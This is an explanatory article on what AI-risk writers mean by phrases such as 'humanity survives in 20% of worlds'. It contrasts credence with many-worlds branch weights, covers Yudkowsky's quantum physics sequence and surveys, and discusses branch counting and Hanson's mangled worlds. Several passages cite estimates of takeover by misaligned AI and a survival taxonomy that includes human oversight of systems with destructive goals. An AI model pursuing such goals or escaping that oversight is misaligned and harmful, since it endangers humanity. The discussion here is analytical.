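# "Fraction of worlds" talk about AI survival and the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics

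## What does it mean to say that humanity survives "in 20% of worlds"?

People who write about the dangers of advanced AI often state a probability as a share of worlds, timelines or branches, as in "humanity survives in 20% of worlds". Usually the writer means only that they are 20% confident humanity will survive. A few writers are referring to the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, which some physicists accept, in which history keeps splitting and every outcome of a quantum event happens somewhere. Others have in mind a thought experiment in which history starts over a hundred times and humanity survives in twenty of the runs.

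### The idiom in use

In *Worlds where we solve AI alignment on purpose*, Dickens (March 2026) argued that the probability of human extinction could not be below 25% on the current course. (Alignment is the problem of giving an AI system goals that its makers, and people generally, would endorse.) He used the Apollo programme as a model of how a civilisation behaves when it solves a hard problem, then listed the ways in which the present differs: companies drop safety commitments that become hard to meet, and investment in AI's abilities is more than a hundred times investment in its safety. His "worlds where ASI goes well" (ASI is artificial superintelligence) are hypotheses that he compares with what he sees around him, and none of them has to exist.

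Ryan Greenblatt and Buck Shlegeris, researchers at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, use the idiom in *The inaugural Redwood Research podcast*. Greenblatt puts the chance of a takeover by misaligned AI at about 35% and the chance of any catastrophic outcome at about 50%. Shlegeris then asks how good "the other 50% of worlds" are, using "worlds" to talk about ordinary probability. Later, however, Greenblatt lists "Everett branches" among the things that probably exist, unless physicists are badly confused. (Hugh Everett proposed the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics in 1957.) He adds that the word "probability" becomes less clear-cut when one thinks hard about a multiverse. Listeners have to work out from context which kind of world is meant.

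The literal use appears on LessWrong, a forum that has long discussed many-worlds. *What are the surviving worlds like?* (KvmanThinking, 2025), posted in February 2025, asks about the "variations of the universal wave function which still contain human-y beings". A wave function mathematically describes a quantum system, here the whole universe, so the question concerns real branches. But the post closes by asking what life is like "conditional on our survival", which is the language of probability. One reply suggested that a nuclear war or an engineered pandemic had set AI back without killing everyone. That would answer equally well the question of how humanity is most likely to survive, which doesn't involve branches.

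"Timeline" has a second meaning that causes its own confusion. In AI circles, a person's "timelines" are usually a forecast of when advanced AI will arrive, and "short timelines" means soon. Scott Alexander uses both senses in his Astral Codex Ten post *My AI Opinions*. Under the heading "Timelines", he gives a 25% chance that AI will be able to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs by 2027, a 50% chance by 2034 and a 75% chance by 2045. Later he predicts that "in most timelines" AI will surpass human geniuses before human-level AI has finished spreading through the economy. There he means possible futures, and "most" reflects his median estimates of four years for AI to surpass human geniuses and ten years for human-level AI to spread through the economy.

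Figures like these reached a much larger audience in September 2026. According to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026), a resignation post by Jacob Coxon, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, drew more than 110 million views. His colleague Evan Hubinger then put the odds of human extinction within a decade at over 10%. Axios noted that such a number can be "shorthand for enormous uncertainty" inside a laboratory, but that almost nobody would board a plane on those odds. Restating the 10% as a share of worlds may also lead newcomers to think that the other 90% of worlds exist and are safe.

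### Credence and possible worlds

A credence is a person's degree of belief in a statement, on a scale from 0 (certainly false) to 1 (certainly true). Philosophers often describe credences using possible worlds, which are complete ways things might be, for all one knows. Someone who has not heard last night's football result has in mind worlds where the home side won and worlds where it didn't, and spreads a total credence of 1 over them. Only one of these worlds need be real. On this reading, "humanity survives in 20% of worlds" means that the possible worlds in which humanity survives carry 0.2 of the speaker's credence, however many such worlds there are.

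Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne give the practice a scholarly form. In their taxonomy, which Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, in *AI Survival Stories*, use to estimate "P(doom)", the probability that AI destroys humanity, there are four ways to survive:

- technical plateau: the science proves too hard, and AI never becomes extremely powerful;
- cultural plateau: humanity bans the research that would make it so;
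- alignment: extremely powerful AI arrives, but its goals keep it from destroying humanity;
- oversight: people reliably detect and disable any system that has destructive goals.

To get a total, they take the stories in order and ask how probable each one is if all the earlier ones have failed. If someone answers 5%, 5%, 10% and 2%, for example, the probability that all four fail is 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.90 × 0.98, or about 0.80. This person can say that humanity survives in about 20% of worlds. Of that total, 5 percentage points come from a technical plateau, a little under 5 from a ban, about 9 from alignment and less than 2 from oversight. These numbers describe one person's beliefs, and someone else can choose different ones without disagreeing about any law of physics.

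The figure also depends on what "survives" means. Cappelen and colleagues look a few thousand years ahead and count a drastic, lasting fall in population or a loss of human autonomy as failure to survive, but not a loss of political control to AI alone. A writer who counts only literal extinction will reach a higher survival figure from the same expectations about the future.

### Superposition, Born weight and decoherence

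Talk of branches comes from quantum mechanics, the theory of matter at the scale of atoms. A quantum system can be in a superposition, a state that combines several alternatives at once. Each alternative has a number called its amplitude, and the squared size of the amplitude is the alternative's Born weight. For example, a particle might either trigger a detector or miss it, with amplitude 0.447 for a click and 0.894 for silence. The Born weights are then about 0.2 and 0.8, and they sum to 1, as Born weights always do. The Born rule, which Max Born put forward in 1926, equates the probability of an outcome with its weight. A physicist who repeats the experiment many times should therefore hear a click in about 20% of the runs.

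Unlike probabilities, amplitudes can be negative or complex, so they can cancel. Suppose a particle can reach the same spot by two routes, with amplitude 0.5 by one and −0.5 by the other. The amplitudes add to zero, so the particle never arrives there, although adding the routes' weights, 0.25 each, would give a 50% chance. Physicists call this interference. While it occurs, we can't treat the routes as separate histories, each with its own share.

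Decoherence stops this cancellation. If air molecules or stray light bounce off the particle differently on each route, the surroundings carry a trace of the route taken. The two alternatives then no longer combine, and the particle turns up at the spot half the time. Large objects leave such traces constantly and very quickly. This is why decoherence lets physicists treat the alternatives open to a large object as nearly classical histories and read the squared amplitudes as probabilities, as Wallace (2007) explains in *The Quantum Measurement Problem*.

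Decoherence does not remove any of the alternatives. According to the Schrödinger equation, which governs how quantum states change, a detector that meets a superposed particle enters a superposition of clicking and staying silent. Anyone listening then enters a superposition too. Yet no one has ever experienced both outcomes at once. Wallace, a philosopher of physics, describes this difficulty, known as the measurement problem, as having a very accurate recipe for making predictions but no satisfactory theory of why the recipe works.

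### The many-worlds interpretation and its rivals

Everett left the equation unchanged. Both alternatives persist, one with a listener who heard a click and one with a listener who did not, and decoherence keeps them from interfering with each other. Each is a branch, a part of the quantum state that behaves as a separate, roughly classical history. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Many-Worlds Interpretation of Quantum Mechanics* (2002), this splitting happens everywhere, not just in laboratories. A world at a given moment has one past and many futures. Each world has a weight, its squared amplitude, which in a sense measures its size, but people in a low-weight branch feel exactly as real as people in a high-weight one. The boundaries between branches are approximate because "object" and "definite position" have no exact definitions, but the entry argues that the approximation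 works for all practical purposes.

Physicists and philosophers dispute the many-worlds interpretation, and its rivals give the detector's 0.2 a different meaning. Dynamical collapse theories alter the Schrödinger equation so that a superposition of large-scale alternatives soon shrinks, at random, to one of them. Only one result occurs, and 0.2 is the probability of getting a particular one. Hidden-variable theories keep the wave function and add something to it. In Bohmian mechanics, the best known of these, particles always have definite positions, which make up the one world that people see, and the 0.2 expresses ignorance of exactly where the particles started. The label "Copenhagen" covers several views, most of which treat the quantum state as a tool for predicting measurements rather than a description of what exists.

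Wallace points out that collapse and hidden-variable proposals change the mathematics of quantum mechanics rather than just interpreting it, so some of them could in principle make different predictions in experiments that nobody has yet done. A claim about the branches in which humanity survives therefore refers to something real only if something like Everett's view is correct. Someone who believes in collapse could keep the number as the chance that humanity survives, but there would be no other branches in which it does.

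### Weight, number and reruns

If "worlds" means branches, "humanity survives in 20% of worlds" can be a claim about physics in two ways. First, it may mean that the branches in which humanity survives advanced AI have a total Born weight of 0.2. This total is the survival weight, W. W makes sense only relative to a branch point, the moment from which one considers the histories that diverge. For example, the branches that start from 1900 include many in which the people now building AI were never born. If many-worlds is correct, W has some value whether or not anyone knows it, and a person can be very wrong about it.

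The sentence could also mean that one in five branches contains survivors. Counting branches and adding up their weights give different results in the detector example, where a click has 20% of the weight but, if each result makes one branch, 50% of the branches. Treating all branches as equally probable, whatever their weights, is called branch counting, and the word "fraction" can suggest it. It is also unclear whether there is a definite number of branches.

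The rerun reading doesn't require a multiverse. It says that if history were restarted from 1 January 2026 a hundred times, humanity would survive in twenty of the runs. This leaves open what can vary from run to run. If only quantum events can turn out differently, the frequency of survival over many runs should be close to the survival weight. If the weather or the personalities of chief executives can also vary, the frequency may well be different.

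### A digit of pi and a quantum coin

Two examples illustrate the difference between the readings. Someone who has not looked up the billionth decimal digit of pi should have credence 0.2 that it is a 0 or a 1, since there are ten possible digits. A quantum coin is a device whose result depends on a quantum event. If the coin is loaded so that heads has Born weight 0.2, someone who knows how it works would also say "20%" before the toss.

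| Reading of "20% of worlds" | The digit of pi is 0 or 1 | The quantum coin lands heads |
|---|---|---|
| Credence | 20% | 20% |
| Share of Born weight | 0% or 100%; the person does not know which | 20% |
| Share of branches by number | 0% or 100% | 50% if each result makes one branch |
| Share of imagined reruns | 0% or 100% | About 20%, if the coin falls afresh each time |

The digit is a settled fact: already true or false in every future branch, though people may not know which. If it is a 7, then it is a 7 in all of them, and no branch holds a luckier mathematician for whom it came out as 1. The coin, on the many-worlds view, lands both ways. (What it means to be 20% confident of heads when both results will occur is a puzzle that Everett's followers have had to work on.)

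Uncertainty about AI can be of either kind. Whether a particular training method gives a powerful system the goals its developers intended may be much like the digit of pi: if the method fails, it may fail in every branch where developers rely on it. Whether a legislature passes an AI law by a single vote might be closer to the coin, if an earlier quantum event determined who attended that day. Commenters on LessWrong have complained that the phrase conflates the two kinds and leads readers to assume that humanity must survive in some branch. Someone who is 20% confident of survival, and whose uncertainty is entirely like that about the digit of pi, should think it 80% likely that humanity survives in no branch.

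## How did many-worlds language enter talk about AI risk?

The best-documented way many-worlds entered writing about AI risk is through Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and was among the first to argue that advanced AI could kill everyone. In 2008 he defended the interpretation in a long series of blog posts, which became standard reading in the LessWrong community. The habit of talking about "worlds where" something is true also has a source in logic and philosophy that is unrelated to quantum mechanics.

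### From Everett to Deutsch

Everett's 1957 paper proposed "relative states" and did not describe many worlds. In his account, once a detector has measured a superposed particle, the particle has no single position, but it has a definite position relative to each state of the detector. According to Quanta Magazine, physicists largely ignored the idea until 1970, when the physicist Bryce DeWitt presented it in *Physics Today*. DeWitt described a universe that constantly splits into equally real worlds, and in 1973 he and Neill Graham published Everett's thesis in a volume they called *The Many-Worlds Interpretation of Quantum Mechanics*.

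DeWitt's wording changed the picture of Everett's proposal as well as its name. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats his "actual splitting worlds" as one version among several. Another, closer to Everett's own proposal, is the "centered world", defined from the standpoint of a particular system, such as a person. In DeWitt's picture, a quantum event in a distant galaxy splits everything on Earth, but it doesn't split a person's centered world.

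David Deutsch, an Oxford physicist who laid much of the groundwork for quantum computing, brought many-worlds to a wide audience in *The Fabric of Reality* (1997). He argued that when a single particle produces an interference pattern, it is interacting with its counterparts in parallel universes, and he challenged sceptics to explain where else a quantum computer's computation could take place. Critics reply that a quantum computer works only while the alternatives inside it keep interfering, so decoherence hasn't yet separated them into branches.

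### Yudkowsky's case for many-worlds

Yudkowsky's series began on 9 April 2008 on Overcoming Bias, a blog he shared with the economist Robin Hanson, and moved to LessWrong when he set up that site the following year. In his guide to the posts, *The Quantum Physics Sequence*, he writes that many-worlds "wins outright given the current state of evidence". As well as explaining the physics, he used the controversy in *Quantum Physics and Many Worlds* as a test case for his ideas about reasoning, including Occam's razor, the preference for simpler theories. He thought a good reasoner could settle the matter without waiting for a new experiment.

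In *Many Worlds, One Best Guess*, Yudkowsky started from the fact that, gravity aside, the same simple laws seem to govern every small system that physicists have tested. To consider how to generalise from those cases, he borrowed a puzzle from the philosopher Nelson Goodman, who invented the word "grue" for things that appear green before a certain date and blue after it. Every emerald seen before that date fits "all emeralds are grue" as well as "all emeralds are green", yet nobody expects emeralds to turn blue. Yudkowsky thought that a law which holds for small systems but gives way to collapse at some unknown size was the same kind of bad generalisation.

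Yudkowsky answered the common objection that countless unseen worlds are extravagant by arguing that Occam's razor penalises extra laws, not extra objects, just as billions of galaxies don't count against astronomy. He measured a theory's complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that would produce its predictions. A program that runs the Schrödinger equation already produces every branch, and adding a collapse rule makes it longer. He also argued that collapse would be a very odd law, random and discontinuous, with effects that spread faster than light. In another post, *If Many-Worlds Had Come First*, he imagined a history in which physicists accepted Everett's view from the start and somebody later proposed collapse, an idea he thought nobody would take seriously.

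The series was much less radical about everyday life. In *Living in Many Worlds*, Yudkowsky responded to a reader's worry that buckling a seat belt here might make a counterpart elsewhere leave theirs undone. He said it doesn't, and that ordinary reasons for acting still apply. He compared terrible branches that nobody here can affect with the horrors of the twelfth century, and suggested treating every world outside one's own future as part of a "generalized past".

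Yudkowsky also kept probability apart from physics. Weeks before the quantum series, in *Probability is in the Mind*, he asked readers to imagine a coin they know is biased, without knowing which way. They should give heads a probability of 50%, which describes their knowledge, even though the coin itself would not land heads half the time. Quantum mechanics looked like an exception, since on the Copenhagen view, as Econlib (2014) put it in recommending the series, some events are "fundamentally random" and not just hard to predict. Many-worlds removes the exception, because its equation fixes the whole future and no event is random. Yudkowsky admitted that he could not explain why observed frequencies would then follow the Born rule, and he pointed to Hanson's "mangled worlds" proposal as one possible answer.

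So a careful reader of the series would not have concluded that a 20% credence is the same as a 20% share of branches.

### What LessWrong readers believed

Not all of Yudkowsky's readers accepted many-worlds. The site's 2011 survey, which 1,090 people took, asked how likely the many-worlds hypothesis was to be true. *2011 Survey Results* gives a mean answer of 56.5% and a median of 65%. A quarter of respondents said 30% or less and a quarter said 80% or more. The mean was 51.6% in 2012, 47.6% in 2014 and 50.1% in 2023, when 428 of the 558 participants answered the question. Answers in 2023 were still widely spread, with quartiles of 20% and 80%.

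In 2011, people with the strongest ties to the community, judged by their time there, their standing on the site and how many of Yudkowsky's posts they had read, gave many-worlds a higher probability than newcomers did. His posts may have persuaded them, or people who already liked the idea may have been more likely to stay. Skill in physics seems to have made little difference. In 2012, respondents who said they could solve the Schrödinger equation gave many-worlds an average probability of 54.3%, against 51.3% for those who could not, a gap small enough to be due to chance.

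The wording also led to disagreement. At least one version asked whether many-worlds was "more or less" correct. Some respondents took that to cover any interpretation that makes the same predictions, which would justify an answer near 100%. Someone else replied that many-worlds and collapse make different predictions.

### What physicists believe

In 2025, *Nature* surveyed more than 1,100 researchers about interpretations of quantum mechanics. CERN Courier's *The measurement problem, measured* (2025) reported that Copenhagen came first, followed by views that treat the quantum state as an observer's knowledge or belief, and then many-worlds. Gizmodo's *After 100 Years of Quantum Mechanics, Physicists Still Can’t Agree on Anything* gives 17% for the knowledge-based views, 15% for many-worlds and 7% for Bohm's theory. It also reports that 64% chose something other than Copenhagen, including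 the 16% who wrote in their own answer.

Few respondents were sure of their choice. In the Physics Forums thread *Physicists disagree wildly on what quantum mechanics says about reality*, DrChinese calculated that 3% of the 1,101 respondents were confident in many-worlds and 6% in Copenhagen. The 3% is about one in five of those who chose many-worlds. The Quantum Insider's *A Century Into Quantum Mechanics, Physicists Still Can’t Agree What It Means* (2025) reported that only 20% of respondents who work on quantum foundations or philosophy picked Copenhagen, the textbook view.

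These figures can't be compared directly with LessWrong's, because *Nature* asked physicists for their favourite among several views, while LessWrong asked for a probability. A physicist who gives many-worlds 30% may still choose Copenhagen. Both surveys also depended on who chose to reply. But *Nature*'s figures are evidence against one defender's claim, made on LessWrong in support of the series, that a plurality of theoretical physicists, perhaps a majority, accept many-worlds. An earlier poll doesn't support that claim either. Anton Zeilinger and colleagues questioned 33 people at a 2011 conference on quantum foundations, and MIT Technology Review's *Poll Reveals Quantum Physicists’ Disagreement About the Nature of Reality* (2013) puts many-worlds at 18%, which is six people, and Copenhagen at 42%. In a survey of philosophers by David Bourget and David Chalmers, 19% favoured many-worlds,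 22% favoured hidden variables and 24% were agnostic, according to SelfAwarePatterns' *What physicists believe about quantum mechanics*.

### Is the matter closed?

Some of the best objections to Yudkowsky's case for many-worlds come from people who grant most of his premises, such as Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist who works on quantum computing. In *Why Many-Worlds is not like Copernicanism*, Aaronson agrees that many-worlds is the "obvious, straightforward" reading of quantum mechanics if one takes the theory to describe the whole universe and assumes that no future discovery will change the picture. But he doubts that people are entitled to treat the second assumption as settled. The step from interference experiments to real worlds seems to him much more "brittle" than the step from astronomical observations to a moving Earth. If quantum mechanics turned out to fail for large enough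 objects, the argument for other branches would fail too.

*Debugging the Quantum Physics Sequence*, posted on LessWrong itself, objects instead that Yudkowsky argues mostly against collapse and leaves out a class of theories that describe a single real world without it. By the standards of mathematical physics, the post argues, these theories looked about as plausible as many-worlds. Bohm's theory is the familiar example. Another is the proposal by Gerard 't Hooft, a Nobel laureate in physics, that quantum behaviour emerges from a deterministic system at an extremely small scale.

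Everett's supporters reply that Bohm's theory keeps the wave function, so all the branches are still in it. Deutsch called such theories parallel-universe theories "in a state of chronic denial". This is a good reply if a pattern in the wave function is enough to make a world with people in it, which Bohm's followers deny. It doesn't apply to 't Hooft, who doesn't treat the wave function as fundamental. "Wins outright" is therefore too strong. Many-worlds may well be the simplest reading of the equations as they stand, but the unexplained Born rule and the untested rivals leave a good deal of doubt.

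### "Surviving worlds" in AI writing

On 1 April 2022 Yudkowsky published a LessWrong post titled *MIRI announces new "Death With Dignity" strategy*. He wrote that humanity was not going to solve alignment and that people should instead help humanity "die with dignity". The post closes with questions and answers, in one of which he says that of course it was an April Fools' joke, or else a preview of what he might need to say later.

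Yudkowsky measured dignity in log-odds of survival. If p is the probability of survival, the odds are p/(1 − p), and their base-2 logarithm is the log-odds in bits. Raising p from 0.1% to 0.2% roughly doubles the odds, which adds about one bit, as does raising it from 50% to 67%. He chose the unit because he pictured the chance of success as an S-shaped curve, nearly flat at the bottom, where a lot of good work barely moves p. In log-odds the curve is a straight line, so each piece of work counts equally.

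Measuring progress in bits can mislead someone who is unsure how hard the problem is. Suppose they consider two worlds equally likely, one where the chance of survival is 0.1% and one where it is 50%. A project that adds one bit only in the first world raises their overall probability of survival by 0.05 percentage points, while one that adds a bit only in the second raises it by more than 8 points.

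"Worlds" in that example are hypotheses about the one situation people are in, and Yudkowsky's post mostly uses the word the same way. He wrote that the surviving worlds would be ones where people had faced their bad odds and were ready when something unexpectedly went right. He also warned against planning for a convenient but improbable world. People who make three assumptions with a 10% chance each, for instance, are planning for a one-in-a-thousand situation. Two months later, in *AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities*, he wrote that surviving worlds have a plan by now, and that the present world did not look like one of them. Yudkowsky believes in real branches, but the advice in both passages would be the same with "scenarios" in place of "worlds".

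In *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails*, published in August 2022, the independent alignment researcher John Wentworth argued that humanity probably survives anyway in worlds where engineers can find and fix alignment problems by trial and error, so researchers should concentrate on worlds where trial and error fails. Dickens's phrase "worlds where ASI goes well", from March 2026, uses "worlds" in a similar way. KvmanThinking's 2025 post also asks about surviving worlds but means real branches, which brings it close to "quantum immortality", the idea that people should always expect to find themselves in a branch where they are alive.

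Yudkowsky's views on physics also spread beyond LessWrong. *If physics is many-worlds, does ethics matter* appeared on the Effective Altruism Forum, a site for people who try to work out how to do the most good. Its author admits to not knowing much physics, names Yudkowsky as a supporter of many-worlds, and asks what would follow for ethics if the interpretation is true.

### Possible worlds in philosophy and planning

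A LessWrong reader asked where the site's "informal many-world model" came from. A long-standing contributor replied that most people had picked it up by osmosis and that it had almost nothing to do with quantum mechanics. He explained that the worlds where alignment is easy are outcomes in a model of one's own uncertainty. He gave the example of a reasoner who supposes that some unknown computer program generates everything and assigns probabilities to the candidate programs. Yudkowsky's argument from program length rests on the same idea. Another participant said that he would talk this way whatever he believed about physics, and guessed that the vocabulary came from modal logic, the logic of necessity and possibility.

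That tradition is older than Everett's paper. In the 1940s, the philosopher and logician Rudolf Carnap worked with "state-descriptions", each of which specifies whether every basic statement in a language is true or false. The two statements "alignment is easy" and "governments cooperate" give four state-descriptions. In *Logical Foundations of Probability* (1950), Carnap gave each description a weight and defined the probability of a claim as the total weight of the descriptions in which it holds. Suppose humanity survives only in the two descriptions in which alignment is easy, and these weigh 0.1 and 0.2. Then humanity survives in 30% of worlds by weight, though in two out of four by number. Carnap considered giving all the descriptions equal weight but rejected the idea because a person who did so could never learn from experience. Even after seeing a thousand black ravens, they would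 think the next raven no more likely to be black than before.

Saul Kripke gave modal logic its now standard form around 1960, in which a statement is necessary if it is true in every world that is possible relative to this one. He later compared these worlds to the 36 ways two dice can land, only one of which happens, and did not think of them as distant places. Jaakko Hintikka, in *Knowledge and Belief* (1962), came closer to what AI writers mean by using worlds compatible with what a particular person knows. Even this approach has trouble with mathematics, because a person may be unsure of the billionth digit of pi although it is the same in every consistent world. Hintikka eventually allowed "impossible possible worlds" for such cases.

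David Lewis is the exception, because he held that other possible worlds are as real as this one, a view he defended at length in *On the Plurality of Worlds* (1986). But his worlds have no physical connection with each other, while Everett's branches share a past and obey a single equation, so accepting either kind of world gives no reason to accept the other.

Planners developed a similar practice without using the logic. Herman Kahn, a strategist at the RAND Corporation, wrote scenarios of nuclear war in the 1950s, and the oil company Shell used scenarios in the 1970s to prepare for more than one future. Anthropic's *Core Views on AI Safety* (2023) sorts research by whether alignment turns out to be easy, hard or close to impossible. It calls these cases "scenarios", and they serve the same purpose as Wentworth's worlds.

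Nobody has shown that AI writers took the idiom from Carnap, Kripke or Kahn, and the contributor's word "osmosis" suggests that most of them couldn't say where they got it. Yudkowsky's influence is easier to establish on literal talk of Everett branches, because the series, the surveys and posts that cite him are all on record. His influence on talk of "worlds where alignment is hard" is only inferred from a shared readership, and the speakers' own accounts count against it.

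## Can branches be counted?

"Humanity survives in most worlds" sounds as if someone counted the branches and found survivors in more than half of them. Many-worlds seems to support this reading because every branch exists, whatever its weight. In *The Many Computations Interpretation (MCI) of Quantum Mechanics*, Mallah (2007) thought it intuitively obvious that the probability of a result should be proportional to the number of observers who see it.

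Experiments rule out the simplest version of the idea, which gives each result one branch. If a physicist runs the detector that clicks with Born weight 0.2 100 times, every possible sequence of clicks and silences has its own branch, and about 96% of these branches contain between 40 and 60 clicks. But the physicist will get about 20 clicks, and the branches with 40 to 60 have a total weight of only about four in a million. *Analysis of Wallace's Proof of the Born Rule in Everettian Quantum Mechanics* (Mandolesi, 2017) gives the general result that when a measurement with n possible outcomes is repeated many times, each outcome turns up about 1/n of the time in most branches, whatever the weights.

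Charles Sebens and Sean Carroll reached the same rule by a different argument. In *Self-Locating Uncertainty and the Origin of Probability in Everettian Quantum Mechanics* (2014), they considered someone whose detector has fired but who hasn't looked at it. This person doesn't know which branch they are in, and the usual advice for someone who may be any of several copies is to treat each as equally likely. That makes a click 50% likely even if its weight is 0.2. In a companion paper, *Many Worlds, the Born Rule, and Self-Locating Uncertainty* (2014), they call this, on the face of it, a "disaster" for Everett's view.

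### Why decoherence gives no number

There doesn't seem to be a correct way to count branches, so we probably can't replace the count of one per result with a better one that finds four times as many branches with silence as with a click. In *The Everett Interpretation* (2021), the philosopher of physics Simon Saunders points out that a single click can come about in countless ways, because heat, air currents, vibrations and scattered light all cause branching. Some of this branching happens "just on opening the laboratory door".

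Decoherence doesn't determine where one branch stops and the next begins. For example, within about a second, the microwave radiation left over from the Big Bang stops two positions of a small dust grain from interfering if they are more than roughly a hundredth of a millimetre apart. Suppose the grain could be anywhere along a one-millimetre line. Dividing the line into tenths of a millimetre gives ten branches, and dividing it into fiftieths gives fifty. Both divisions are coarse enough for the alternatives to behave as separate histories, and nothing in the physics favours either.

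An arbitrary total would not matter if the ratio of click branches to silent branches stayed the same, but nothing guarantees that. A click may set off electronics, make a noise and startle a listener, and each of these leads to its own branching. Alastair Rae's *Everett and the Born Rule* (2008) discusses a case with a million branches for one result and a single branch for the other, where counting branches would make the first result a million times more likely. Rae adds that the numbers of branches would fluctuate, making even an experiment's long-run statistics unpredictable, but real detectors have very stable statistics.

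It is also unclear which branches to count. If every conceivable branch counts, the total doesn't depend on the quantum state, and if only branches with non-zero amplitude count, it still barely does. Saunders (2021), in *Branch-counting in the Everett interpretation of quantum mechanics*, shows this with a measurement of spin, a property of particles that can come out "up" or "down". Reducing the weight of "down" from 0.2 to one in a trillion doesn't change the number of "down" branches. The number falls to zero only when the weight is exactly zero, which never happens because no laboratory can align its magnets perfectly. The count therefore doesn't reflect the weight, which the physicist controls and the statistics follow.

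### A share that changes when nothing happens to it

Even if everyone agreed on what a branch was, naive counting would give inconsistent answers. Suppose a quantum event has two results, A and B, with one branch each, so B's share is 1/2. Later, somebody in the A branch measures something unrelated that has nine possible results. There are then nine A branches and one B branch, so B's share has dropped to 1/10, even though nothing has happened in the B branch and the event that produced it is over.

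This is strange, and it also breaks the rules of probability. The probability of being in a B branch later should be the earlier probability of B multiplied by the probability that a B branch stays a B branch, plus the earlier probability of A multiplied by the probability that an A branch becomes a B branch. That is 1/2 × 1 + 1/2 × 0, which is 1/2. Saunders, who credits Wallace with the argument, uses a second measurement with two results, which moves the other outcome's share from 1/2 to 1/3. Born weights don't have this problem. If A and B each have weight 0.5, the nine A branches divide A's 0.5 among them and B keeps its 0.5.

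Some philosophers might accept the shift. It resembles the Sleeping Beauty puzzle, in which experimenters wake a sleeper once if a coin lands heads and twice if it lands tails, wiping her memory in between. Philosophers disagree about whether she should give heads a probability of 1/2 or 1/3 when she wakes. According to Saunders, Peter Lewis has used the parallel to suggest that this kind of instability is inevitable if probability in many-worlds is uncertainty about one's location. But branching never stops, so the shares would keep changing. People who had forgotten whether A or B happened would have to revise their opinion every time they learned that physicists in A branches had done more experiments.

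### Equal shares at each split

An obvious repair is to divide a branch's probability equally among its successors each time it splits. In the example, A and B get 1/2 each, and the nine A branches then get 1/18 each. B stays at 1/2, so the contradiction disappears.

This rule still conflicts with the Born rule, since it gives a 50% chance of a click to a detector that clicks 20% of the time. Saunders also objects that the rule would permit signalling faster than light, a result he credits to Kelvin McQueen and Lev Vaidman. In a simple example, Alice and Bob are light years apart and share a pair of entangled particles. Alice's particle can give the results 1, 2 or 3, and Bob's can give red or blue. Because the particles are entangled, red always occurs with 1, and blue with 2 or 3. Each of the three combinations has weight 1/3.

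If Alice leaves her particle alone, Bob's measurement produces two branches, and counting branches equally makes blue 50% likely. If she measures hers just before he does, there are three branches, and Bob sees blue in two of them, which makes it 67% likely. With a thousand such pairs, Bob would usually see about 500 blues or about 667, depending on whether Alice had just measured her particles, so she could send him a message instantly. The Born rule makes blue 67% likely whatever she does.

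Yudkowsky had counted faster-than-light effects against collapse, so a version of many-worlds that let people use them would lose one of its advantages. According to *Decoherence, Branching, and the Born Rule in a Mixed-State Everettian Multiverse* (2023), McQueen and Vaidman's argument for the Born rule takes the impossibility of faster-than-light signals as a premise.

### Mangled worlds

Robin Hanson (2001), in *When Worlds Collide*, kept branch counting and looked for a reason why most branches might contain no observers. He noted that decoherence is never perfect, so a little interference remains between any two branches. It makes no difference to a large branch but may overwhelm a small one.

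Suppose a large branch has amplitude 1, a small one has amplitude 10⁻¹⁵, and decoherence has cut the interference between them to one part in 10¹⁰. The small branch's own contribution to the equations is its amplitude squared, 10⁻³⁰. The leftover interference is about 10⁻¹⁰ × 10⁻¹⁵, or 10⁻²⁵, which is 100,000 times larger. What happens in the small branch then depends mostly on the large one. Hanson conjectured that this would "mangle" the people there, either by destroying them or by giving them memories that match the large branch. The Schrödinger equation is unchanged, so, as *Unified Quantum Dynamics* (2025) stresses, the small branches remain in the wave function and only their observers are mangled.

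To get the Born rule from this, Hanson needed to know how many branches of each size there are. Each split multiplies a branch's weight by some fraction, so after many splits the sizes vary enormously. In his example of 10,000 two-way splits with weights of 0.75 and 0.25, half of the total weight belongs to branches above a size about a thousand powers of ten larger than the median branch. Hanson conjectured that the threshold for mangling lies near that size. In that region, the number of branches above a given size is inversely proportional to the size, so doubling the threshold would halve the number of branches left unmangled.

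Suppose every branch now runs the detector. A branch in which it clicks keeps 0.2 of its weight, so it stays above the threshold only if it started at least five times above it, as one branch in five did. A branch in which it stays silent keeps 0.8, so it needs to have started only 1.25 times above the threshold, as four in five did. Of the branches that remain unmangled, 20% contain a click. Counting them gives the Born rule's answer because the count omits the great majority of branches, where the statistics would be wrong.

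The threshold doesn't have to be in exactly the right place. Hanson also worked through an example with 100 measurements of an outcome with weight 0.7 and 10,000 other splits in the background. The threshold could lie anywhere in a range spanning a factor of 10¹⁸⁵, and the observed frequency in most unmangled branches would still be between 0.65 and 0.75.

Hanson's proposal makes predictions that physicists could in principle check, including slight departures from the Born rule in experiments. Hanson (2003), in *Drift-Diffusion in Mangled Worlds Quantum Mechanics*, calculated that these departures could be extremely small. In one version of his model, a result has to shrink a branch by about 43,000 powers of ten before the branch count falls to a third of what the Born rule predicts. This version assumes that mangling is sudden, irreversible and the same everywhere. If mangling depends on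 how recently two branches separated, the departures could be much larger.

Hanson also predicted that people should find themselves in surroundings where decoherence happens about as rarely as possible, because worlds that split less often stay larger and would eventually mangle the others. He called this "potentially problematic" and left the comparison with observations to future work.

Mallah, who also wants to derive the Born rule from counting, doubts that the mangling would occur. Hanson assumed that the terms linking two branches are about as strong as those within each branch. But a term linking a world with a dead cat to one with a living cat describes the dead cat coming back to life in a quantum jump, and such terms must be tiny. To be mangled, the small branch would therefore have to be far smaller than Hanson supposed, and Mallah thinks it would be hard for it to become that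 small without also weakening the interference further.

Mallah also thinks a uniform threshold is unlikely. Suppose experimenters launch a rocket if a spin comes out up and do nothing if it comes out down. After a launch, the world looks unlike most other branches, so there is less around to disturb it, and the count would make "up" more likely just because of the rocket. Mallah calls this the "Rocket Problem". It would matter a good deal for AI, since a world that has lost its human population might be at least as unusual as one with a rocket launch.

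Hanson's conjectures are about how the ordinary equations behave, so calculation could confirm or refute them. He said he knew of no detailed analysis of the repeated, varied interactions that his argument relies on. Until someone provides one, mangled worlds is an ingenious possibility, but too speculative to support claims about how many branches contain survivors.

### Counting branches of equal size

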